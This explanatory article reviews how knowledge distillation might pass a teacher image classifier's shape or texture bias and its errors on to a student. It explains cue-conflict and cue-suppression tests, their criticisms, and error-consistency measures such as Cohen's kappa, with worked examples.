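# Do distilled image classifiers inherit their teachers' shape or texture bias and their errors?

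## Distillation and the cues an image classifier uses

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to match the outputs of an existing network, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to get a small model that takes less compute to run and performs nearly as well as a large one. For image classifiers, which sort photographs into a fixed set of classes, the usual measure of performance is accuracy, the share of test images the student labels correctly. But a student can match its teacher's accuracy without using the same image features or making the same mistakes.

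*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) includes a picture of a cat's outline filled with wrinkled elephant skin. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, gave the label "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, although its top answer for the original photograph of the cat was "tabby cat". A second classifier could be equally accurate on ordinary photographs but label the altered picture a cat. An accuracy test on ordinary photographs would not separate the two classifiers, because cat outlines and cat fur nearly always appear together. If the second classifier became a teacher, its student might also label the altered picture a cat, or it might learn to reproduce the teacher's answers on ordinary photographs by using fur texture.

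### How distillation works

For each image, the last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. It equals 1 in ordinary use, and higher values spread the probability more evenly over the classes.

Ordinary training compares these probabilities with the true label through the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. This loss does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that this division is informative. A trained network may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times larger than its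 chance of being a carrot. They therefore trained the student on the teacher's probabilities over all the classes, known as soft labels. ResNet-50's output for the ordinary cat photograph is an example of a soft label, with 71.1% on tabby cat, 17.3% on grey fox and 3.3% on Siamese cat.

The trouble is that trained networks tend to put nearly everything on one class. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) describes such distributions as "peaky" and possibly less informative, which is the reason for raising the temperature. Take a made-up teacher with three classes and logits of 8, 4 and 0:

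| Class | Teacher's logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8 | 98.2% | 66.5% |
| Fox | 4 | 1.8% | 24.5% |
| Elephant | 0 | 0.03% | 9.0% |

At temperature 1 the soft label is almost the same as the plain label "cat", but at temperature 4 the teacher's ranking of fox above elephant is a large part of what the student has to match.

The student's total loss is a weighted sum of two terms:

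loss = γ · CE(true label, student at T = 1) + α · T² · KL(teacher at T ‖ student at T)

CE is the cross-entropy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which measures how far the student's distribution q is from the teacher's distribution p and is zero when they are equal. The weights γ and α balance the labels against the teacher. Some papers write the second term as a cross-entropy too. This adds only the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which does not depend on the student.

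Suppose a student gives the cat photograph logits of 8 for cat, 0 for fox and 4 for elephant. It chooses cat with exactly the teacher's confidence, but ranks elephant second instead of fox. Its cross-entropy on the true label is 0.018, the same as the teacher's. Its divergence from the teacher is 0.071 at temperature 1 and 0.155 at temperature 4, and multiplying the second figure by T² gives about 2.5. With both weights at 0.5, nearly all of the loss comes from the swapped runner-up, which doesn't affect the cross-entropy on the true label. If distillation does transmit a preference for certain cues, differences like this are one way it could do so.

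The factor T² compensates for the gradients from the soft labels, which shrink as 1/T². Hinton and colleagues showed that at high temperature, with the logits for each image centred on zero, the gradient with respect to a student logit z_i approaches (z_i − v_i)/(N·T²), where v_i is the corresponding teacher logit and N is the number of classes. In that limit, distillation amounts to matching the logits by least squares. At lower temperatures, the loss gives much less weight to classes whose logits are far below the average. This can help if those logits are mostly noise, but hurt if they contain useful information.

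There is no standard setting for the weights. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with considerably less weight on the true labels than on the teacher. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) used temperature 4 for their experiments on ImageNet, the standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They set the weight on the teacher term as low as 0.1 for one pair of networks and as high as 0.9 for another. Distilled students can therefore be under fairly weak or very strong pressure to match their teachers, and a student that doesn't inherit a property under one setting might inherit it under another.

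An early experiment with handwritten digits suggests that soft labels can teach a student things its own training images don't show. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained without a teacher and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft labels. The large network had trained on digits shifted by up to two pixels, but the images used for distillation contained no shifts, so Hinton and colleagues concluded that the student had learned some of the teacher's way of generalizing from shifted digits. The error counts alone don't establish that, since the teacher's training differed in other ways too. A follow-up provides stronger evidence. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images, and the student still labelled 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after they adjusted a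 single constant, its built-in offset for that class. They chose the adjustment on the test set, which inflates the figure somewhat.

A student can be trained to match its teacher's internal features as well as its outputs. In *FitNets*, Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014) trained the student's middle layer to reproduce the output of the teacher's middle layer, which they called a hint, by minimizing the squared difference between the two. Because the layers usually differ in size, a small extra mapping, trained with the student, converts the student's features to the teacher's dimensions.

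In *Contrastive Representation Distillation*, Tian, Krishnan and Isola (2019) argued that the output-matching loss treats each class separately and so misses dependencies between the outputs. Their alternative, CRD, pulls the student's feature vector for an image towards the teacher's vector for the same image and pushes it away from the teacher's vectors for many other images.

Recent work still draws on CRD. *Representational Difference Distillation* (2026), for example, builds on the code and pretrained teachers that Tian and colleagues released. Which layers a student matches may have a large effect on what it inherits. Ojha and colleagues point out that a student that matches only a middle layer can still differ from its teacher in every later layer.

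### Shape and texture

A cue is a property of the image that predicts the class. Geirhos and colleagues define shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including inner contours as well as the outline. They define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as fur, skin or a wall of bottles, but not a single bottle.

Ordinary photographs usually contain both shape and texture cues, and either may be enough to classify them. The clearest evidence comes from BagNets, networks that classify an image from small patches without using their arrangement. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, far too small to show a whole object's shape, a BagNet still placed the correct class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet test images, compared with 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50. Training therefore puts little pressure on a network to learn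 shape if local patterns already provide most of the accuracy it can reach.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks follow shape or texture when the two disagree. They built 1,280 cue-conflict images from 16 everyday categories using style transfer, which gives one picture the surface appearance of another. All four networks they tested had already classified every source object and source texture correctly, so both cues were recognizable to them. Ten people also classified the images, seeing each for a fraction of a second, under instructions that favoured neither cue.

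Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks chose the texture more often, with shape fractions of 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Later work calls this fraction "shape bias", although *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) dispute how well the test isolates a preference. People seem to find shape hard to ignore, since a separate group told to pick the texture still showed a substantial shape bias.

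The preference for texture could have come from the design of the networks or from the photographs they trained on. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet, which contains one altered version of each ImageNet image. They replaced the image's texture with the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434, and kept the label. A stylized lemur keeps roughly the form of a lemur, but its surface may be brushstrokes from any painting in the collection, so texture no longer predicts the class. Results for the BagNet with 9 × 9 patches support this. When trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet, it had a top-five accuracy of 10.0%, against 79.0% for ResNet-50.

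Training on the stylized images raised ResNet-50's shape fraction from 22% to 81%. The architecture was identical, so the original network's texture preference must depend heavily on its training data. Geirhos and colleagues made the cue-conflict images with a different style-transfer method from the one used for Stylized-ImageNet, so the network is less likely to have just learned the quirks of one method.

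The shift came with lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where the stylized network's top answer was right 60.18% of the time, against 76.13% for the standard network. Training on both kinds of image together brought the figure back to 74.59%. Unlike the imaginary pair of classifiers, then, the real pair are not equally accurate, and an experimenter who uses the stylized network as a teacher has a teacher that is weaker on ordinary photographs.

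It is also a demanding test of distillation. If the student sees only ordinary photographs, texture works as well for it as it did for the standard ResNet-50. The true labels then don't favour shape, so any push towards shape has to come through the teacher's outputs or features.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

All the networks in the 2018 comparison were convolutional (the "CNNs" of the title). A convolutional network passes small filters over the image, and each filter responds to a patch of neighbouring pixels. Later layers combine the results of earlier ones, so the area of the image that feeds into a feature grows with depth. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) explains that this area stays centred on one location. The design builds in an assumption that nearby pixels are more closely related than distant ones.

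*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which drops most of that assumption. It cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, and turns each into a list of numbers with a code for its position. An operation called self-attention then lets every patch draw on information from every other patch, starting in the first layer. The position codes initially carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn from data which patches are adjacent.

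Because of this freedom, transformers need more training data. When trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularization, Dosovitskiy and colleagues' transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of comparable size. After training on 14 to 300 million images, they matched or beat the best convolutional networks of the time.

Convolutional networks can learn to use shape, as the ResNet-50 trained on stylized images did, but they differ from transformers in what they learn easily from a given set of images. This matters when a transformer teacher is distilled into a convolutional student, because the student might be able to approximate the teacher's outputs on the training photographs while computing them very differently.

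### What it would take to show inheritance

The claim that a student "becomes like" its teacher can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

- **Equal accuracy:** student and teacher are right about equally often.
- **Equal cue preference:** when shape and texture conflict, both follow shape about equally often.
- **Equal errors:** they are wrong on the same images.

Two classifiers that each mislabel 20 out of 100 photographs are equally accurate, but they could share all 20 errors or none. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about four by chance, so researchers use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, rather than a raw count. Equal cue preference doesn't show that two classifiers behave alike on individual images either, because each might follow shape on half of the cue-conflict images, but on opposite halves. Shared errors also don't necessarily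 come from shared cues, because some photographs are blurred, cluttered or wrongly labelled, and almost any classifier would make errors on them.

Even a close resemblance between student and teacher is weak evidence of inheritance on its own, because both have usually trained on the same photographs with the same labels, and that alone makes networks alike. Ojha and colleagues found that a teacher and a student trained without it gave the same label to at least 75% of ordinary ImageNet test images. A better test compares the distilled student with an independent student, which is the same network trained on the same images without a teacher. Ojha and colleagues give the example of a teacher that recognizes cats by the face and an independent student that uses the fur. If the distilled student relies on the face more than the independent one does, distillation has plausibly caused the difference,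 but if both rely on it equally, the teacher has had no effect on this cue.

Two runs of the same training also differ by chance, so some gap between a distilled student and an independent one will appear even if distillation has no effect. Ojha and colleagues accounted for this when they compared which regions of an image each network relied on. They also compared two independent students with different random starting points. Neither should be systematically closer to the teacher, so each should be the closer one about half the time. A distilled student has to be closer than an independent one clearly more often than that to show an effect of distillation.

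The baseline should also match the distilled student in training length and accuracy. In the ImageNet experiments by Ojha and colleagues, the independent students trained for 90 passes through the data and the distilled students for 100, a small but avoidable mismatch. Accuracy is a larger concern. They tuned distillation to improve the student, and a more accurate student will agree more often with an accurate teacher whether or not it has inherited any of the teacher's tendencies. They therefore also tested distilled students that were no more accurate than the independent one. One such student, trained to match the teacher's outputs, scored 69.23% against the independent student's 70.03%. Images altered to fool the teacher still fooled this distilled student more often than the independent one, a difference that better accuracy cannot explain.

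Soft labels might also change a student regardless of which teacher produced them. To test this, Ojha and colleagues made soft labels without a teacher, by adding random noise to the true label and spreading out the result. They measured how often the student kept the same answer when an image's colours changed. The artificial labels improved this stability only marginally, and less than labels from a teacher trained on images with altered colours. A claim that students inherit shape bias needs the same kind of control, since soft labels from any source could shift a student towards shape.

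## Measuring preference for shape or texture

Whether a student has inherited its teacher's shape bias depends on how one measures that bias. The usual method is the cue-conflict test that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2018. Since 2022, several groups have objected to the test's images, its scoring or both, which affects how to interpret a distilled student's score.

### The cue-conflict test

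The test uses 16 categories. Five are animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five are vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six are household objects (bottle, chair, clock, knife, oven and keyboard). Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten per category, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The animal textures are mostly close-ups of skin or fur. For many man-made objects, the texture picture shows many of the same object crowded together.

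They then blended object and texture pictures by style transfer. This method adjusts an image's pixels step by step, using a pretrained network to compare the image with both pictures. The image's features at each position should resemble those of the object picture, which keeps the contours in place. The Gram matrix of its features should resemble that of the texture picture. This matrix records how strongly each pair of features occurs together across the whole image, but not where, so it can capture fur without capturing the outline of a cat.

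The dataset has 1,280 images, five for each pairing of 16 shape categories with 16 texture categories. In 80 of them, the shape and texture come from the same category, such as a bicycle covered in bicycle texture. The analysis excludes these because their cues don't conflict, which leaves 1,200 images.

An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 classes, so its outputs must be mapped to the 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues did this with WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, in which "tabby cat" falls under "cat". *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) describes the calculation, which averages the class probabilities within each category, ignores classes outside the 16, and takes the category with the highest average as the network's decision.

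Averaging the class probabilities within each category, rather than adding them, can change the decision. Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.6 to one dog breed, 0.1 to "Indian elephant", and the rest to classes outside the 16 categories. If the dog category contains 100 classes and the elephant category contains two, the averages are 0.006 for dog and 0.05 for elephant, so the decision is "elephant". Adding the probabilities would make it "dog". Two studies can therefore report different scores for the same network if they convert its class probabilities into category decisions differently.

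The score itself is a simple fraction:

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

A decision that matches neither cue doesn't count. Studies also differ in how they combine the categories. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median of the category scores, which can be far from the pooled score for all images. If a network follows shape in 90 of 100 counted decisions in one category and in 1 of 10 in each of two others, the pooled score is 0.77 and the median is 0.10.

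### Limits of the ratio

Two made-up models, each tested on the 1,200 conflict images, illustrate the main problem with the score:

| | Shape decisions | Texture decisions | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 | 600 | 400 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.50 |

Model B has twice the shape bias of model A, but it labels only half as many images by their shape. Its shape bias is higher because it labels fewer than half as many images by their texture as model A does.

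The same thing could happen in distillation. Suppose model A is an independent student and the teacher has a shape bias of 0.50. A distilled student that makes 200 shape decisions and 200 texture decisions matches the teacher's score, although it follows shape no more often than model A. A distilled student that makes 400 of each also scores 0.50, but it plausibly learned something about shape from the teacher. Distinguishing these two students requires the counts, because their ratios are the same.

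Even the counts are imperfect, because each image allows only one decision. Model A may well recognize the shape in many of the 600 images that it labels by texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, therefore propose measuring the two cues on separate images. Their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, has shape images, which are white contours on black, and texture images, which are rearranged patches from inside an object. For each image they find the rank r of the correct answer in the network's full list of predictions, and then average the reciprocals:

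sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/r_i

A correct answer contributes 1 if it is ranked first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. Each network gets one sensitivity for shape and another for texture.

Kim and colleagues' experiment with quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, is probably the closest real case to the worry about distillation, since both methods produce versions of existing networks that need less memory or compute. As they reduced the precision of several ResNets from 32 bits to 2, accuracy on ImageNet fell but shape bias on the cue-conflict test rose, even though the networks were getting worse at recognizing shapes. On REFINED-BIAS, sensitivity to both shape and texture fell, and sensitivity to shape fell proportionally more.

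Kim and colleagues report a similar disagreement between the cue-conflict test and REFINED-BIAS for adversarial training, which trains a network on images with tiny changes chosen to cause errors. Twelve ResNet-50s trained this way had a significantly higher shape preference than the baseline on the cue-conflict test (p = 0.00005), but not on REFINED-BIAS (p = 0.49). Kim and colleagues count this against the cue-conflict test because they expected adversarial training to favour neither cue. If that assumption is wrong, the cue-conflict result could be the correct one.

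REFINED-BIAS has its own problems as a replacement for conflict images. Its shape images come from ten categories with distinctive forms, such as hourglasses, and its texture images from ten others, such as strawberries, so a gap between the two sensitivities partly reflects the choice of categories. It also measures how well a network recognizes each cue alone, which doesn't show which cue the network relies on when both are present. Geirhos and colleagues built conflict images because networks do badly on sketches, which look very different from their training photographs. Kim and colleagues reply that convolutional networks still classify 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images in REFINED-BIAS correctly.

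Another criticism of the test is that it restricts networks to 16 categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test records "cat", because "rabbit" is not one of the 16. The convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested labelled an average of 4% of cue-conflict images by shape without the restriction and 20% with it, so many of the recorded shape decisions were not the network's first choice. The average share labelled by texture rose less, from 21% to 30%. These averages imply a shape bias of 0.16 without the restriction and 0.40 with it. However, the people in the 2018 experiment also had only 16 options, so comparing networks with them requires the same restriction.

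In the original paper, Geirhos and colleagues plotted the score, a ratio, next to the share of images that counted towards it. When a study reports only the ratio, readers can't tell what share of the images it is based on.

### Unequal cues in the test images

A test of preference works best when both cues are equally visible. Style transfer doesn't guarantee this, and one cue nearly disappears in some of the blended images. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture category of cue-conflict images. The participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. Agreement between participants, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. On the REFINED-BIAS images, 66 people got 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures right.

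People's strong shape bias on the test may therefore be partly due to textures they couldn't identify. The networks had recognized every source picture, but blending two pictures can make the shape or texture hard to recognize. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that a substantial fraction of the blends seemed hard for both people and networks. Blends in which only one cue is clear bias the score toward that cue. Those in which neither is clear distort the score less, because the decision will often match neither cue and be excluded.

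The background is a more specific source of imbalance, because style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture and gives a network more places to find evidence for the texture class. Studies of young children, who tend to extend a new word to objects of the same shape, use objects whose texture stops at their edges. Tartaglini and colleagues made the cue-conflict images more like these objects by fading the background texture to white in six steps, and tested each version.

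They also changed the task. Each trial used an anchor image, a second image with the same shape and a third with the same texture. They extracted each image's features from the layer before the network's output, and counted a shape decision if the anchor's features were closer to those of the shape match. This procedure counts every trial. With the full background, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet made only 2% shape decisions, even fewer than in the original test. With a white background it slightly favoured shape. Vision transformers reached 70 to 80%. The supervised networks followed a very similar pattern under the original classification procedure, so the change of task doesn't explain the result.

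An untrained ResNet-50 with random weights also favoured shape. The anchor and the shape match lined up exactly in this experiment, so overlapping pixels could have made them similar. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions and varied their size, and every network still made more shape decisions than texture decisions. The preference weakened with unfamiliar shapes and textures, and some networks favoured texture when the objects were large. But in that test, the untrained ResNet-50 was near chance when the objects were randomly positioned, and the ImageNet-trained networks made more shape decisions than their untrained counterparts. This is better evidence that training had taught them something about shape.

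Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, found the background effect in a much wider range of networks. Removing the background texture raised the scores of 86 networks consistently and substantially. For ordinary networks, the rise was about as large as the one stylized training produced on the standard images. A network could therefore score higher because it ignores the background better, without representing the object any differently.

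As a control in the original paper, Geirhos and colleagues cut texture pictures to the silhouettes of objects and put them on a white background. The networks preferred texture less strongly on these images, but the ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet still chose shape more often than the standard ResNet-50. Tartaglini and colleagues point out that filling a silhouette this way erases inner contours, such as a cat's eyes, and can bring in recognizable parts of another object. Both versions of the white-background test have flaws, but their results suggest that the size of the texture preference depends heavily on the images.

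The background matters less when comparing two students than when comparing networks with people, because both students see the same images. But a white background might still shrink or widen the gap between a distilled and an independent student, because the networks' shape decisions increased at different rates as the background faded. Testing the students on both sets of images would take little compute.

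People answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the 16 categories. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, by Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, argues that these icons steered them towards shape. In a 2018 control, people tried to choose the texture and still mostly failed. This suggests that the icons don't fully explain people's preference for shape, but the evidence is limited because the control used the same icons.

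### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues' more basic objection is that a network may follow texture when shape and texture conflict because the texture is more conspicuous, yet depend mainly on shape when it classifies ordinary photographs. To measure this dependence, they removed one cue at a time and recorded how much accuracy the network kept.

They chose 50 photographs for each of the 16 categories and altered them in four ways. Cutting a photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the squares disrupts the overall shape. A 6 × 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up the shapes of parts. A smoothing filter that preserves strong edges reduces texture, and conversion to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people classified the same images, choosing from written category names instead of icons. Each figure below is accuracy on the altered photographs as a share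 of accuracy on the originals:

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

CLIP is a vision transformer trained to match pictures with their captions. The basic ResNet-50 has by far the largest loss of accuracy, which occurs under the 6 × 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape (the contours of parts) and have no inherent bias towards texture. In 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50 lost more accuracy from the 6 × 6 shuffle than from smoothing.

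The columns are hard to compare because the alterations differ in strength. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements on 800 photographs, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network that depended equally on both cues would probably lose more from the shuffle. The shuffle also adds a grid of false edges. As a control, the researchers laid the edges of an 8 × 8 shuffle over intact photographs. The basic ResNet-50 scored 0.540 on these and 0.069 on the fully shuffled ones, so the edges alone may account for nearly half of the loss. With a 4 × 4 grid, the scores were 0.809 and 0.548.

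Part of the dispute is about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues define texture so that it can contain small shapes, like the individual bottles in a wall of bottles, while Burgert and colleagues count the contours of parts as shape. If a network recognized a cat from an eye and an ear, wherever they appeared, Burgert and colleagues would say it uses local shape. Geirhos and colleagues might say it relies on local features instead of the global form, but both groups would agree that it doesn't use the whole outline.

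The most useful comparisons for distillation are within each column, between networks facing the same alteration. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, yet modern training more than doubled the accuracy kept under the 6 × 6 shuffle. If a distilled student gets stronger data augmentation than the independent student, an experimenter could easily mistake the effect of the augmentation for the teacher's. Cue suppression also works on datasets that have no cue-conflict images. When Burgert and colleagues applied it to other kinds of images, networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture. Shape bias may therefore not be the trait to look for in every student.

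However, a network that loses little accuracy when a cue is disrupted may still use that cue. People use shape, yet they kept the most accuracy in every column, including the two that disrupt shape, because they are better at recognizing damaged pictures. A student that improves in every column has become more robust, which doesn't necessarily mean it has moved towards shape. If it has inherited its teacher's bias, its pattern of losses across the columns should become more like the teacher's.

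Kim and colleagues tested this method and the triplet test of Tartaglini and colleagues on ResNet-50s trained in different ways. Neither detected the expected shift towards shape in networks trained to encourage it. However, only three networks were trained directly for shape, and this is a fair check of the two methods only if such training works, which it may not, at least for the shape of whole objects.

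### Local and global shape

A network can resist changes of style without being sensitive to an object's overall form. Wen, Li and Lee (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Shape Bias?*, built a test to distinguish the two. They took 2,400 ImageNet photographs and made two scrambled versions of each with a texture-synthesis program, which starts from random noise and matches the Gram matrices of the original. The scrambled versions of an owl keep its eye and feathers but not their arrangement. The network compares features from its final layer to pick the odd one out of the three pictures, which should be the intact photograph. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

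| | Cue-conflict shape bias | Odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.4% | 69.4% |
| Vision transformer, small | 37.7% | 70.9% |
| Vision transformer, base | 43.1% | 54.8% |
| Vision transformer, large | 53.8% | 68.5% |

People scored 85.5%. The networks rank differently on this test than they do by shape bias, and the transformers have no clear advantage. The ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which does well on cue-conflict images, was no better than the ordinary ResNet-50. Maps of the pixels that most affected a network with stylized training often highlighted a single feature, such as an owl's eye. Wen and colleagues conclude that stylized training teaches networks to find local shapes that remain when the style changes.

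In a second experiment, they added 100 stylized images per class to ordinary training, and odd-one-out accuracy rose slightly, from 69.4% to 73.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the baseline was a public model and they trained the other network themselves. When they instead trained a network to separate intact photographs from scrambled ones, it reached 98.6%, but this didn't improve its accuracy on stylized images, which was 24.9%, slightly below the baseline's 26.1%.

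The 98.6% result is also a reason for caution about the odd-one-out test, because a network that trains on scrambled pictures could learn to detect traces of the synthesis program without learning much about the objects in them. The test also measures whether a network's features change when the global shape does, not whether the network uses global shape to choose a class.

The 2018 paper contains some evidence for the other side. Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNets, which classify images using only small patches, on Stylized-ImageNet. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the correct class was among the top five answers for 48.9% of stylized test images, compared with 79.0% for an unrestricted ResNet-50. So a good part of the ResNet-50's performance depends on something larger than a 33-pixel patch. It needn't be the whole object, though, since an eye or a head in close-up can be larger than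 that. I think the two results together suggest that the network uses medium-sized parts, though neither test isolates them.

 A student of a stylized teacher could therefore inherit a high cue-conflict score together with the teacher's indifference to global form.

### Evidence for a claim of inheritance

A study that claims a student inherited shape bias should report how many decisions matched the shape, the texture or neither for the teacher, the distilled student and the independent student. The claim is much stronger if the distilled student makes more shape decisions than the independent one. If the only difference is that it makes fewer texture decisions, its higher ratio of shape to texture decisions may just mean that it recognizes less.

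The study should also include a cue-suppression test on ordinary photographs, altered in the same way for all three networks. If a teacher keeps most of its accuracy when texture is smoothed but loses a lot when the squares are shuffled, the distilled student should be closer to that pattern than the independent student is. The peculiarities of style transfer would not easily explain such a difference.

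Finally, the comparison needs several training runs of each student. Some of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of images. If decisions were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 percentage points for model A, with 800 counted decisions, and about 7 for model B, with 200. The true margins are probably wider, because the images reuse the same 160 objects and 48 textures. Neither margin includes variation between training runs. Suppose three independent students score 0.22, 0.27 and 0.34, and three distilled students score 0.30, 0.33 and 0.36. A study that trained only one of each could report that distillation raised shape bias by as much as 14 points or lowered it by as much as 4.

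## Measuring whether two classifiers err on the same images

Shape bias is a single figure for the whole test set, so it can't show whether a student repeats its teacher's mistakes. Researchers have to check that by comparing the two networks image by image.

### Agreement and error consistency

The simplest comparison is agreement, the fraction of images to which both classifiers give the same label, right or wrong. Its weakness is that it rises with accuracy. Two classifiers that are each right on 95% of images must agree on at least 90% of them, even if they never err on the same image.

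Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency that corrects for this. It ignores the labels themselves and uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. The correction is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for comparing human raters:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the fraction of images on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong. "Expected" is what that fraction would be if their errors were unrelated. For classifiers with accuracies p₁ and p₂,

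expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Kappa is 1 if the classifiers are right and wrong on exactly the same images, 0 if their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and negative if they overlap less.

Take two classifiers that are each 80% accurate on 1,000 images, so that each makes 200 errors. Chance predicts that they share 40 errors, but they actually share 120:

| | B right | B wrong |
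|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 720 | 80 |
| **A wrong** | 80 | 120 |

The observed overlap is (720 + 120)/1,000 = 0.84 and the expected overlap is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore 0.16/0.32 = 0.50, halfway between chance and perfect overlap.

The agreement between these two classifiers could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.84, depending on how often they give the same wrong label to the 120 images they both get wrong, but kappa is 0.50 in every case. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) also defines error consistency with a single count of joint errors, regardless of the labels. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) proposes supplementing error consistency with misclassification agreement, which applies kappa to the predicted labels for only the images both classifiers get wrong. If A and B give the same wrong label to 90 of the 120 images, and would do so for 12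 by chance given how often each uses each label, their misclassification agreement is (90 − 12)/(120 − 12), or 0.72. This measure is useful for distillation because soft labels show the student which wrong classes the teacher ranks highest.

### The ceiling set by unequal accuracy

Students are often less accurate than their teachers, which limits how high kappa can go. If a teacher is right on 80% of images and its student on 70%, then only one of them is right on at least 10% of images, so the observed overlap cannot exceed 0.90. The expected overlap is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, so kappa cannot exceed (0.90 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or about 0.74. This student would score about 0.74 even if it erred on every image its teacher got wrong.

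The same gap in accuracy matters more as both networks improve:

| Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 0.80 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.74 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.62 |
| 95% | 85% | 0.46 |
| 100% | 90% | 0 |

The last row follows from a proof in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) that kappa is 0 whenever exactly one classifier is perfect. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a network's kappa with people must therefore approach 0 as the network's accuracy approaches 100%. Such a network could have a kappa near 0 even if it uses the same cues as people.

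Accuracy also limits how low kappa can go. Klein and colleagues write that kappa can take any value from −1 to 1 when two classifiers have equal accuracies, but −1 is possible only if both have 50% accuracy. Two classifiers with 80% accuracy are both right on at least 60% of the images, so their kappa cannot fall below −0.25.

The ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet is about 16 percentage points less accurate on ordinary photographs than the standard one, so kappa between them can be at most 0.64. This ceiling can also distort the comparison between a distilled and an independent student. If the teacher is 80% accurate, the ceiling is 0.74 for an independent student with 70% accuracy and 0.86 for a distilled student with 75% accuracy. The distilled student might then have a higher kappa only because its accuracy is closer to the teacher's. Ojha and colleagues avoided this problem in some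 of their tests by comparing students of equal accuracy.

### Kappa as a rate of copying

Klein and colleagues also offer a way to interpret values between 0 and 1. In their model, one classifier copies the other's result, right or wrong, on a random fraction c of the images. On the rest it is right or wrong independently. If the two have equal accuracies, they match on all the copied images and at the chance rate on the others:

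observed = c + (1 − c) · expected

Putting this into the formula for kappa gives κ = c. In the worked example, a student with a kappa of 0.50 behaves as if it copied its teacher's result on half of the images, including 100 of the teacher's 200 errors. On the other half, it would get 20% wrong at random, including 20 of the teacher's remaining 100 errors, so the two would share 120 errors in total.

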